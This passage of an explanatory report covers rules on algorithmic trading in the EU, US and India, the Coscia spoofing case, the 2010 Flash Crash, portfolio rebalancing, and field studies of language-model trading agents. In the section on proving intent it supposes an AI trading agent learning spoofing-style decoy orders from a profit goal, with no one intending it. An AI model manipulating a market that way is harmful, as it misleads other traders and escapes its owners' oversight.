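ESMA expects even firms whose trading doesn't count as algorithmic to have safeguards against erroneous orders, such as maximum order values, under the general duties that apply to all investment firms. The definition therefore affects how detailed a firm's obligations are more than whether it has any. The European Commission wrote in its memorandum accompanying RTS 6 that the risks of algorithmic trading can arise in "any trading model supported by electronic means". That is a good reason to regulate electronic orders in general, regardless of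 who or what set their parameters.

### American rules for all electronic orders

The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced the US market access rule, which requires brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or alternative trading system to maintain risk controls and supervisory procedures that limit their financial exposure. Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC charged under this rule. "Market access", as defined in the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, depends on a firm's connection to the venue, so the same requirements apply whether a person types an order or a neural network generates it. Nobody has to decide whether a detailed alert determined any part of an order. The disadvantage is that the rule, unlike RTS 6, does not separately require firms to test an algorithm before using it.

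The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, reached a similar position after first trying to define algorithmic trading. Its Regulation AT, proposed in 2015, used a definition much like MiFID II's. It exempted an order only if a person had entered every parameter by hand and no computer had any further discretion. The proposal would have required some trading firms to register. It would also have given the agency access to their source code without a subpoena, which the industry strongly opposed.

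The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in 2020 and later that year adopted risk principles for electronic trading that apply to exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruption from electronic trading, apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and promptly report significant disruptions to the agency. The controls now apply regardless of how automated a trader is, but the agency gave up the registration requirement that would have shown it which firms were trading by algorithm.

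### India's orders per second

In its circular of 4 February 2025, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), India's securities regulator, SEBI, set rules for private investors who write their own trading programs. These investors must register a program with the exchange, through their broker, only if it exceeds a set number of orders per second. Tiwari (2025) reports in *NSE issues compliance standards to regulate algo trading from August* that this threshold is 10 orders a second. An investor may share a registered program only with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents.

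SEBI told brokers to categorise orders above the threshold as algorithmic, a rule that is easy to check. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), from the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE), goes further. It treats every order that a client sends through an API, a connection for programs, as algorithmic, and requires a tag even when the order is below the threshold. In practice, India therefore has a wide category based on the channel an order comes through, and a speed threshold that determines who must register.

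Speed is a poor guide to how much a person has delegated. An execution algorithm running at the average pace in Beason and Wahal's records is at about one 390th of the Indian threshold. An agent that moves someone's entire savings once a day is even slower. EU law also counts messages, but only to identify high-frequency trading. One of the conditions for that category is an average of at least two messages a second in one instrument or four a second across a venue.

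Programs that investors buy are subject to stricter rules, whatever their speed. The exchange must approve each one, and SEBI classifies them by whether the user can see their logic. A "white box" algorithm discloses its logic to the user, and anyone could replicate it. If the logic is hidden, the algorithm is a "black box", and its provider must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on it. Any change to a black box's logic requires a fresh registration. This rule is reasonable for strategies written in advance, but read literally, it would require a new registration each time an agent revised its strategy while trading.

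India also restricts what these programs can do. The exchange doesn't permit algorithmic market orders, so a private investor's program can't send the 400-share market order that she could enter by hand. The Financial Express' *April 1 new rules* (2026) reports that, from April 2026, API traders must log in manually with two-factor authentication once every 24 hours and connect from a registered, fixed internet address. An investor can meet the login requirement without looking at any of her program's trades.

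Brokers and software vendors got the framework delayed from August to October 2025. Many brokers then needed longer, so it became binding on all brokers only on 1 April 2026 (SEBI, 2025). Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported in November that the exchange had tightened the fixed-address rules again.

### Who answers for bought-in software

Many firms buy or rent their trading software. Under RTS 6, a firm remains fully responsible for algorithms it buys, and it needs enough knowledge and documentation to meet that responsibility. ESMA adds that the firm must be able to monitor, suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent. If the supplier is outside the EU and is not authorised there as an investment firm, the EU firm is solely responsible for compliance with RTS 6. By the same reasoning, a European fund manager that builds an agent on an American company's language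 model would answer to its regulator for the agent's orders.

The knowledge requirement is difficult to meet when the supplier treats its algorithm as a trade secret. If the firm cannot meet a technical requirement itself, ESMA accepts, as a partial substitute, a contractual promise from the supplier that the system complies. The firm is still responsible if the promise is false, so it has a reason to question the supplier, but it may not be able to check the answers.

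Responsibility can also extend along a chain of firms. According to ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2016), when a fund manager merely passes a client's order to a broker that uses algorithms, only the broker is trading algorithmically. If the manager's own program generated the order, ESMA's 2026 briefing treats the executing broker as engaged in algorithmic trading too, and both firms have duties. ESMA's example involves two firms and leaves open how far the same reasoning applies to a broker whose private customer has written an agent.

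India has a simpler arrangement, in which the broker is the principal and the software provider acts as its agent. The broker alone handles investors' complaints. SEBI doesn't regulate the providers directly, although they need the exchange's approval to operate.

### Lending out access to the market

Some brokers let clients send orders straight to a venue under the broker's own trading code, which EU law calls direct electronic access. These clients can decide the exact fraction of a second at which an order enters the market and how long it stays there. Orders sent through an ordinary online broker don't count as direct access, however quickly they travel, because the customer doesn't have that control over timing.

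A client doesn't have direct access if the smart router is part of the broker's systems, because she no longer controls the timing of her orders. She may have direct access if the router is part of her own systems.

A broker that provides direct access is responsible for its clients' compliance with the algorithmic trading rules, even if it runs no algorithms itself. It shares this responsibility with clients that are authorised investment firms and bears it alone for all others. ESMA therefore wants the broker to run pre-trade controls separate from the client's and to keep exclusive authority over their settings.

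US practice allows one exception. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff said in 2014 that a broker may hand control of particular regulatory checks to a client by contract, but only if the client is also a broker-dealer, is better placed to apply the checks, and is not trading for its own account. In both systems, a firm that sells access to its market connection keeps some responsibility for how its clients trade.

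### What compliance staff must understand

RTS 6 requires compliance staff, who check that a firm follows the law, to have "at least a general understanding" of how its trading algorithms operate. They must stay in continuous contact with the people who have detailed technical knowledge of the algorithms. Compliance staff must also be able either to operate the kill function themselves or to reach someone who can at any time, and they need enough authority to challenge the traders.

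In its 2026 briefing, ESMA infers from this that trading algorithms should be explainable, and that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. RTS 6 doesn't clearly require that much. A compliance officer can understand in general how Q-learning works without being able to explain why a large neural network sold XYZ at 10:14. Training can provide that general understanding, but if the rule requires explanations of particular trades, some systems now in use might not comply, because Borch found that even developers may be unable to give them. ESMA has not specified how much explanation is enough.

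### Proving intent

Responsibility for an algorithm's orders is easier to assign than guilt for manipulation, which may depend on what someone intended. The defendant in the leading spoofing case, *United States v. Coscia*, was the futures trader in Wellman's example. He had asked a programmer to build software to place those orders. A Chicago jury convicted him in 2015 of spoofing and commodities fraud, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017.

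Coscia argued that his large orders were real, since anyone could have traded against them, and that cancelling orders is normal. Both points were true, but prosecutors had to show that he already intended to cancel the orders when he placed them. Much of their evidence came from the design of the software. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy". The software cancelled the large orders after a set time, or as soon as someone began to trade against one. This account fitted trading records from one exchange, where about 36 percent of his small orders were filled, compared with 0.08 percent of his large ones.

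The court also explained that stop orders and "fill-or-kill" orders are lawful even though they may end in cancellation. The trader intends these orders to trade under certain conditions and cancels if those conditions aren't met, whereas a spoofer never wants the large order to trade.

If an agent learned the same pattern from an instruction to maximise profit, the records might show the same gap between small and large orders, but no programmer could testify about a decoy. Investigators would have to look for intent elsewhere, such as in the reward the developers chose and the market in which they trained the agent. A simulated market built to reward the agent for frightening other traders with orders it then cancels would be much stronger evidence than an instruction to make money, because every trader has that goal.

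What people knew once the agent was trading can also be evidence of their intent. RTS 6 requires firms to monitor their trading for signs of manipulation, record who made and approved each material change, and be able to identify the algorithm behind every order. If an alert showed a manager a suspicious pattern and she left the agent running, these records could help prove that she accepted it. That might still not establish spoofing in the United States, where CFTC guidance requires more than recklessness. A fraud-based manipulation charge would be easier to bring because recklessness can be enough.

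If nobody knew, there may be no one to convict of spoofing. Azzutti's concern about agents that manipulate regardless of anyone's intentions applies to exactly this case. EU law covers more of it, because the Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals, and a regulator can impose civil penalties without proving intent. Criminal penalties under the EU's separate directive do require intent. A regulator can also act against the firm's controls, since RTS 6 requires testing to ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". That route avoids the question of intent entirely, though it punishes careless testing and not the manipulation itself. (Whether language-model traders find such strategies by themselves is a separate, empirical question.)

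### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, can add to these duties only where software meets its definition of an AI system, which excludes programs that follow rules written entirely by people. A trailing stop is therefore algorithmic trading under MiFID II but not AI under the Act. For systems that qualify, the Act prohibits some uses, imposes strict obligations on "high-risk" ones, requires disclosure for others, and leaves the rest unregulated.

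ESMA notes that AI-based trading is not currently on the AI Act's high-risk list, which is subject to annual review. The list does include software that assesses a person's creditworthiness. A trading system may still have disclosure duties if it is meant to interact directly with people. For example, a chatbot that takes an investor's instructions would have to make clear that she is dealing with AI, but the Act has no similar requirement to tell the seller on the other side of her trade.

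Most of the practical control over AI in trading therefore comes from MiFID II and RTS 6, neither of which specifically addresses AI. ESMA recommends that firms cover AI in their annual self-assessment, and it treats retraining a model as a reason to consider retesting the system. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

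## How execution and portfolio instructions pass decisions to software

Most investors ask for what they want in ordinary words rather than choosing one by one which order parameters to delegate. The software then needs a value for every parameter the request leaves out. MacKie-Mason and Wellman give "liquidate my holdings in sector S in an orderly manner" as one example of an indirect instruction. Someone must turn "orderly" into a rule about how fast to sell before a program can act on it. That rule will then apply in every kind of market, including kinds that neither the investor nor the rule's designer anticipated.

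### Three rules for spreading out an order

Brokers supply such rules ready-made. *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking* (Gensler, 2010), given when Gensler chaired the CFTC, describes how a client used them. The client used a drop-down menu to choose a period, a maximum share of the market's volume, and how much of the order other traders could see. After the client clicked "OK", the algorithm began sending orders.

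A time-sliced order splits a trade evenly over a set period. If a pension fund wants to buy 200,000 shares of XYZ over five hours, the program buys 40,000 an hour, whether trading is quiet or busy. Traders call this TWAP, after the time-weighted average price it aims to match.

A volume-weighted order aims to match the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, which is the total money traded in a period divided by the total number of shares traded. The program uses past days to forecast how trading will be spread over the five hours, then splits the order in the same proportions. If it forecasts that a quarter of the trading will come in the first hour, it buys a quarter of the order, or 50,000 shares, in that hour. The fund should pay close to the market's average price if the day's trading follows the forecast.

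A participation-rate order trades in proportion to market volume as it happens. The client picks the fraction p of all trading, including the program's own, that the program should account for. If everyone else trades V shares, the program has to trade x = p(x + V) shares, so x = V × p/(1 − p). At 10 percent, the program buys one share for every nine that others trade, so it completes the 200,000 shares when the others have traded 1.8 million. That might take until lunch on a busy day or until the next morning on a slow one.

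| Rule | What sets the speed | When it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Time-sliced | The clock | At a time the client chose |
| Volume-weighted | A forecast of volume | At a time the client chose |
| Participation rate | Actual volume | When enough others have traded |

None of these rules includes a worst acceptable price unless the client adds one. The participation rate uses volume to measure how much the market can absorb, so the program trades more only when other people do. This can be less cautious than it looks, because volume can rise while the market's capacity to absorb trades shrinks.

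### Selling 75,000 contracts at nine percent

On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the Flash Crash, US share prices fell 5 to 6 percent in under five minutes, then recovered most of the loss in the next fifteen or so. CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report on the investigation by the two US regulators' staff, highlighted one sell order. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to protect the shares it owned against a fall in prices. The report did not name the company, but officials confirmed that it was Waddell & Reed of Kansas, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010).

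The company used an execution algorithm with a target of 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". A person had fixed the quantity and the percentage, but the speed of selling depended on how much everyone else traded. If the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 900 a minute and needs 83 minutes to finish. If volume rises to 40,000 a minute, the same instruction makes it sell 3,600 a minute and finish in 21 minutes.

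The program's own sales counted towards the volume, but this alone could not cause runaway selling. For every 100 contracts that others traded, the program had to sell 9, then 9 percent of those 9, and so on. This adds up to 9.9, the figure given by p/(1 − p). The more serious feedback came from other traders. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, and each resale added to the volume that the program was counting. According to the regulators' report, in 14 seconds just before the price hit bottom, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At a steady 9 percent, that much trading would require the program to sell roughly 2,700 more contracts, far more than the firms had absorbed.

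By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or 2,700 a minute. It completed the whole order in about twenty minutes, so it must have sold the other 40,000 at more than twice that pace, while prices were recovering. The rule worked the same way in heavy trading whether prices were falling or rebounding.

The same company had run a sell program at least as large within the previous year. According to the report, it combined manual trading that time with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. The two days also differed in other respects, so the comparison is only suggestive. It does show that the company had other ways to sell and that people chose among them.

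### How much the order caused

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the contracts trade, disputed the emphasis on this order as soon as the report came out. It said the order was a legitimate hedge and was designed to adapt to the market's liquidity. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's volume. The seller accounted for less than 5 percent of sales during the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

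The 5 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a program that targets 9 percent of the previous minute's volume will trade less than 9 percent of the current minute's volume whenever volume is growing. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, the program's share is 4.5 percent. One would therefore expect its share to be low at the worst moment of a panic, even as it sells more contracts each minute.

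Gross volume is also the wrong comparison, because a high-frequency trader who sells 1,000 contracts and buys 1,000 back leaves nothing for anyone else to hold, whereas the mutual fund company was selling for good. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade and found that the combined net holdings of all the short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts over four days, including the day of the crash. The program had sold nearly six times that many by 2:45. Longer-term buyers and arbitrageurs had to take the rest, and by then buyers' waiting orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of their depth at the start of the day. The paper is not independent support for the official account, though, since the regulators drew on an early version of it.

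Researchers have disagreed about what kind of orders the program sent. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that it never sent an order priced to trade at once, which would mean that it waited for buyers and did not chase the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen used data from Waddell & Reed and reported that half of the sell orders were market orders. Kirilenko and colleagues described both positions without choosing between them, but the seller's own records are the more direct evidence.

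Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* (2019) offers a rival explanation, with suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down. Arbitrage normally spreads the effect of a large order over several markets. Without it, the seller depended on the buyers in one market, at great cost to itself. This explanation still involves a large seller, so it differs from the official account mainly on why the market couldn't absorb the order.

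In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the order book millisecond by millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no relationship to later price movements. They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and find that the sell order and the day's unsettled conditions are enough to explain it. They acknowledge that nobody can rerun the day and that researchers have no access to the other algorithms that were active.

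In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) compare several crashes with the price falls that their model predicts from the quantity sold. The 2010 fall was somewhat larger than predicted, and they suggest that overly rapid selling may have made it worse. They also warn that a large order can move prices significantly even if it is only 5 or 10 percent of a day's volume. Overall, the evidence suggests that the 2010 order probably contributed to the fall, and that its speed is a plausible part of the reason. It is not known how far prices would have fallen if the rule had sold more slowly.

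### Keeping a portfolio at 60/40

An instruction about a whole portfolio leaves out even more. Suppose an investor asks a provider to keep 100,000 dollars at 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds, with a band of 5 percentage points. The program should not trade while shares make up between 55 and 65 percent of the portfolio.

If shares rise 25 percent and bonds don't move, she has 75,000 dollars of shares in a portfolio of 115,000, or 65.2 percent. The program has to sell, but her instruction doesn't determine how much. It could sell 6,000 dollars of shares to return to the target of 69,000, or only 250 to return to the edge of the band at 74,750, and either sale would follow her instruction.

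A 100,000-dollar portfolio starts at its target of 60 percent shares. If the shares rise 20 percent and the other holdings keep their value, shares make up 64.3 percent of the portfolio. A band rule, which trades only when that percentage leaves a set range, sells nothing if the range includes 64.3 percent. A calendar rule, which restores the target on a fixed date regardless of drift, sells 4,800 dollars' worth of shares.

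| Rule | Shares rise 20% | Shares rise 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar, back to target | Sells $4,800 | Sells $6,000 |
| Band, back to target | Sells nothing | Sells $6,000 |
| Band, back to edge | Sells nothing | Sells $250 |

Even the "5" is ambiguous, because some rules measure the band as a percentage of the target. Five percent of 60 is 3 points, so her upper limit would be 63 percent and the 20 percent rise would trigger a sale after all.

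If she accepts the provider's defaults, the decisions divide up roughly like this:

| Choice | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| The 60/40 mix and the 5-point band | The investor |
| Which funds count as "shares" and "bonds" | The provider |
| How often to compare the portfolio with its target | The provider |
| Whether to return to the target or to the edge | The provider |
| Whether to use deposits and dividends before selling anything | The provider |
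| Which holdings to sell first, which can affect her tax | The provider |
| Whether to trade today, what and how much | The program, from the provider's rules and current prices |
| Size, time and price of child orders | The broker's algorithm, if the order is large enough to split |
| Whether to suspend the rule in a crash | The provider, or nobody if the rules don't mention it |

The investor made two choices, and the mix was the most important one because it affects her long-run risk far more than the date of a sale does. ESMA still has reason to list rebalancing decisions as algorithmic trading, though she may believe that she made all the important choices herself. A slider setting or a prompt to a language model leaves the same things unspecified.

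### Why a band makes sense

Trading costs justify leaving a portfolio slightly out of balance. In *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing*, Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone (2025) give the saving in these costs as the reason for threshold rules.

Let d be the number of dollars by which her shares exceed their target. Her risk barely changes when d is small but rises quickly as d grows, so kd² is a reasonable measure of the harm, where k reflects how much she dislikes being off target. Selling one more dollar of shares reduces the harm by about 2kd and costs her c in fees and spread. Selling is therefore worthwhile only while 2kd is greater than c, and she should stop once d falls to c/(2k).

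That stopping point is the edge of the band, so when costs are proportional to the amount traded, the best rule is to sell 250 dollars, not 6,000. The drawback is that this leads to many small trades. If shares rise another 1 percent, the program has to sell about 260 dollars more. With a fixed fee for each trade, it makes sense to trade further into the band, because a bigger sale incurs the same fee and postpones the next one. The right choice between target and edge therefore depends on how her broker charges, which her instruction didn't specify.

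### Funds that buy when the market rises

A leveraged fund aims to deliver a multiple of an index's daily return. When the index gains 1 percent, a 2x fund should gain 2 percent, and a −1x fund, which bets against the index, should lose 1 percent. Buying one amounts to a standing instruction to keep the fund's exposure to the index at that multiple of its assets.

Suppose the fund starts the day with assets A and exposure LA, and the index returns r. The exposure grows to LA(1 + r), while the assets become A(1 + Lr). To keep its promise for the next day, the fund needs exposure of LA(1 + Lr). The difference is the trade it has to make:

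L(L − 1) × r × A

For a 2x fund, L(L − 1) is 2 × 1 = 2, and for a −1x fund it is (−1) × (−2) = 2. If each fund has 100 million dollars and the index rises 1 percent, each must buy 2 million dollars of exposure. The 2x fund's assets have grown, so it now has too little exposure for its size. The −1x fund has lost money, so its short position is too big for its remaining assets, and it buys back part of that position. When the index falls, both funds sell.

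Someone who buys the −1x fund because she expects the index to fall may be surprised that the fund buys whenever the index rises. This way of trading also loses money when the market fluctuates without a trend. If the index gains 10 percent one day and returns to its starting level the next, the 2x fund and the −1x fund each lose 1.8 percent.

The formula also covers the balanced portfolio if bonds stay flat. With L at 0.6, L(L − 1) is −0.24, so after a 25 percent rise in stocks, a portfolio that started at 100,000 dollars sells 6,000 dollars of stock. Any fund with L between 0 and 1 sells when the market rises, which tends to dampen the rise, while funds with L above 1 or below 0 buy, which tends to amplify it. Two instructions to "keep the exposure constant" can therefore push a market in opposite directions, depending on L, which the investor chose for a different reason.

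### Formal and real authority

The investor with the 60/40 portfolio still has control in that she can change her target or close her account at any time, but she doesn't choose the individual trades. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) provides terms for this situation. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions.

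Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who can investigate the options and make proposals. The principal learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and the agent learns enough with probability e. When the principal is informed, she picks what she prefers. When only the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly would be worse. The agent therefore makes the effective decision with probability (1 − E)e, although the principal keeps the right to overrule him. If an investor looks closely at one proposed trade in twenty and the program always has a proposal ready, the program has real authority over 95 percent of the trades.

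An investor who understands the portfolio mix she chose keeps real authority over it. Real authority over the timing and size of each sale passes to the program, and through it to the people who wrote its rules. MacKie-Mason and Wellman expect humans to keep "ultimate control" over their trading agents, and also expect much trading to become fully automated for all practical purposes. Both predictions can hold if ultimate control means formal authority.

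Aghion and Tirole's model fits software imperfectly. Its agent has interests of his own and investigates less if the principal often overrules him. A rebalancer has no interests of its own and calculates just as well under close supervision. However, the provider that wrote its rules does have interests, which may differ from the client's.

### When the provider sets the target

The SEC's 2022 case against three Charles Schwab subsidiaries concerned a robo-adviser, a service that uses software to assign clients a portfolio, usually from a questionnaire, and then manage it. Schwab's service charged no advisory fee, but each portfolio held between 6 and 29.4 percent of its assets in cash. Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

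According to the SEC, Schwab told clients between 2015 and 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios, even though its own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave them with lower returns for the same risk. Schwab's subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC objected to misleading statements, not to holding cash as such.

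The conflict of interest in this case lay in the cash target, which the client had formally accepted but was poorly placed to judge. It did not depend on any faulty trade. A program that keeps 10 percent of a 100,000-dollar portfolio in cash will sell shares after they rise to bring cash back up to 10 percent, and checking each sale against the target would reveal nothing wrong.

### The cost of being predictable

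Even a target allocation chosen in good faith can cost investors money if many of them follow similar rules. When shares outperform bonds, balanced funds end up holding more shares than their targets allow at the same time, and anyone who follows prices can work out that they will soon sell. Harvey and colleagues tried to measure the effect. They couldn't see most funds' trades, so they simulated a 60/40 portfolio using daily futures prices from 1997 to 2023 and calculated how far it drifted from its target under threshold and calendar rules.

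A one-standard-deviation increase in the threshold signal preceded a fall in share returns of about 16 basis points over the next trading day, compared with 17 for the calendar signal. Bond returns rose by a few basis points, as expected if funds were moving money from shares to bonds. Almost all of the effect disappeared within two weeks, which suggests that the sales reflected little new information about what companies were worth. The calendar signal predicted returns only at month-end. Separate data on futures positions and fund flows also showed institutions selling shares when the signals predicted they would.

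From these results, Harvey and colleagues estimate that rebalancing costs institutional investors about 8 basis points a year, or 80 dollars on a fund of 100,000 dollars. On a market of 20 trillion dollars, that is 16 billion a year, or about 200 dollars per US household. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it depends on a rough estimate of how much money follows such rules. Much of what the funds lose goes to whoever trades on the other side, so it is a cost to the funds rather than to investors as a whole.

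Some of it goes to traders who act in advance. Harvey and colleagues call this front-running, by which they mean predicting trades from public prices, not the offence in which a broker exploits a client's order. In a simulation, a strategy based on their two signals had a Sharpe ratio (return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility) above 1 over the whole period.

In their calculations, randomising the rebalancing schedule largely eliminates the cost, all else being equal. But InvestmentNews' *Duke’s Cam Harvey pegs cost of portfolio rebalancing at $16B* reports that pension managers told them they already knew about the risk and had done little because investment committees are hard to persuade. Funds also have practical reasons to keep a schedule. They need cash for monthly payments, and a manager whose benchmark rebalances at month-end will stray from it by trading on another day.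 Sacramento County's pension fund rebalances each quarter, or earlier if the portfolio leaves its band.

L&G (2025), an asset manager, replied that funds can keep their schedules and reduce the cost with an overlay, a separate layer of futures and similar contracts that adjusts the fund's exposure. L&G manages overlays for clients, so it has an interest in that answer. Randomising trade dates makes them harder to predict for the fund's own staff as well as for other traders, which is a drawback for anyone concerned with control.

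### The case for delegating anyway

Investors would not necessarily do better by deciding each trade themselves. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied more than 66,000 US households that made their own trading decisions through a discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4 percent a year, while the market returned 17.9 percent.

A rule also helps when judgment is under most strain. If shares halve, the 60/40 investor has 30,000 dollars in shares and 40,000 in bonds, and a rule that returns to target buys another 12,000 dollars of shares, an order few people would want to place themselves. If shares then double, she ends up with 112,000 dollars, against 100,000 had she done nothing. If they fall another 20 percent instead, she has 61,600 dollars, against 64,000. Harvey writes on CFA Institute's blog that a rebalanced 60/40 portfolio is an active strategy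 and that such rules can deepen losses. The rule doesn't guarantee a better result, but she can judge it in advance, and it carries out a decision she made calmly.

In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi found that the benefits of an automated portfolio tool at an Indian broker depended on how diversified investors already were. Investors who had held fewer than five stocks became better diversified and did better after adopting the tool. Those who had held more than ten traded more, but their average performance didn't improve.

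In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal gains by leaving decisions to a better-informed agent if their interests are close enough, and loses otherwise. A rebalancer with a suitable target meets that condition well, but according to the SEC, Schwab's cash allocations did not.

Many people cannot make the comparison. Parker (2026), in *Discussion of “The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing”*, notes that US households became investors with portfolios to manage as pensions changed from defined-benefit plans, which promise a set income, to defined-contribution plans, in which each worker has an account to invest. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 protected employers who put workers' savings into a suitable default investment when the workers made no choice. Target-date funds, which rebalance automatically and shift towards bonds as retirement approaches, became a common default. Software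 may adjust the portfolio of a worker in such a fund for forty years without the worker ever giving an instruction.

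## Goals and settings given to language-model traders

Anyone who knows a rebalancer's rule and the current prices can work out its next trade. A trading agent built on a large language model is harder to predict, because its owner can give it almost any one-sentence instruction, from "sell half if the price drops 10 percent" to "make a profit". The model has to interpret the instruction, and it reads it alongside a lot of text that the owner didn't write.

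### One turn of a trading agent

A language-model trader works in turns. In each turn, a program collects information, the model reads it and proposes an action, and ordinary code checks the proposal and carries it out. *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), divides this process into perception, memory, reasoning and execution. Only 80 of the studies tested a complete system by letting it trade, whether on past prices, in a simulation or live, and 33 of those 80 did not report explicit trading costs. This is a serious gap because an agent that trades constantly can look profitable when the test leaves out those costs.

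*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day contest in which agents traded twelve memecoins, cryptocurrencies that people buy mainly because they are popular. The paper comes from the DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds such agents. A customer put real money into an account from which only her agent could trade. She set five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for how often to trade, how much risk to take, how large to make each trade, how long to hold, and how widely to spread the money. She could also write strategies in her own words and give each one a priority and an expiry date.

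During the contest she couldn't choose an individual trade herself. She could change her settings, withdraw money that the agent hadn't invested, pause the agent, or order an emergency sale of everything. About every five minutes, the system went through these steps:

1. A program fetched her latest settings and strategies, the coins' prices and volumes, her holdings, and the agent's recent actions.
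2. A template combined all this with the developers' standing rules into one long prompt. Some sentences appeared only at certain slider positions. At risk level 4 or 5, for example, the prompt described newly launched coins as valid candidates.
3. The model chose exactly one action (buy, sell or observe) and gave a line or two of reasons.
4. Code checked the coin, the balance and the size of the trade, and sent the order if it passed.

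The customer wrote at most a few sentences of this prompt. The developers wrote the rest or decided which data would fill it.

### The two fleets

In September 2026 the same group published a longer study, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026). It covers the contest and a second fleet of agents, which traded perpetual futures. These contracts follow an asset's price, never expire, and let a trader hold a larger position than her own money would buy.

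| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August, and continuing |
| Agents | 3,505 funded accounts | 500 to 599 in total, 91 to 117 active at once |
| Market | 12 memecoins | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Money | Real | Mostly paper accounts of $10,000 |
| Turns | 7.5 million | 231,638 |

Neither fleet showed any skill at predicting prices. The median account in the first fleet lost about half its money, and 16.2 percent of accounts finished in profit. Each trade in that fleet cost 2.3 percent in fees. Over the last four days measured, agents in the second fleet made money on 41 percent of their completed trades, compared with 50 percent for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange.

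The group designed both systems, ran them and measured the results, so it had an interest in what it found. Outsiders can check the first fleet's trades on a public blockchain but can see only summaries of the second fleet's records. But a company advertising its agents would be unlikely to publish these losses, and the September paper lists three earlier findings that the group has retracted. The paper trading somewhat favored the agents because it assumed that every order filled at the current price and closed failing positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would have.

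### How settings affected leverage

Leverage is the size of a position divided by the trader's own money in it. A trader with $1,000 can hold a $5,000 position at a leverage of 5, and a 20 percent move in the wrong direction wipes out the $1,000. The exchange closes the position shortly before that point, and traders call this forced closing liquidation.

In the second fleet, each step up the risk slider was associated with a 0.425 increase in leverage, or 1.7 from the bottom of the slider to the top. Barton and colleagues also found that differences between agents' averages accounted for 60 percent of the variation in leverage, so an agent's leverage depended more on which agent it was than on the occasion. The 60 percent includes the effects of everything about an agent that stays the same, such as its slider, strategy text, prompt template and usually its model, so it doesn't measure the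 slider's influence alone.

The researchers conclude that the "operating layer", meaning the settings, prompts and code around the model, determines behaviour more than anything in the strategy text. Their own leverage results fit that conclusion poorly, because when an owner named a leverage in the text, the agent's actual leverage followed it closely (the rank correlation was 0.836, where 1 would mean the two were in exactly the same order). A better reading is that the agents followed the text when it was specific.

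The first fleet showed a similar pattern. Barton and colleagues reported in April that owners who specified exit conditions or changes to settings finished in profit 4.2 times as often as owners who asked their agents to outperform or pick winners. (The September paper repeats the ratio but uses the median as the comparison.) The specific instructions may not have caused the difference, because owners who write them may also be more careful in other ways, such as in deciding when to pause an agent.

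### What the agents were shown

The second fleet's prompt included a list of nine contracts: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers, and the three with the most trading. An agent could trade any of about 100 contracts, yet 46.5 percent of new positions were in the listed ones, 5.2 times as many as random choice would have produced. This doesn't by itself show that the list influenced the agents, because an agent that tends to pick fast-rising contracts might have found the same ones without it.

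Barton and colleagues separated the two explanations with a regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just above and just below an arbitrary cutoff. The third-biggest gainer appeared on the list but the fourth-biggest didn't, although their recent price movements were nearly the same. Agents opened 290 positions in third-ranked contracts and 160 in fourth-ranked ones, a sharper drop than would be expected if they cared only about the gains. The researchers estimated that agents chose a contract 1.75 times as often just inside the cutoff as just outside it, with a margin of error from 1.49 to 2.06. Nothing else about the contracts changes abruptly between third and fourth place, so the list itself probably caused the difference.

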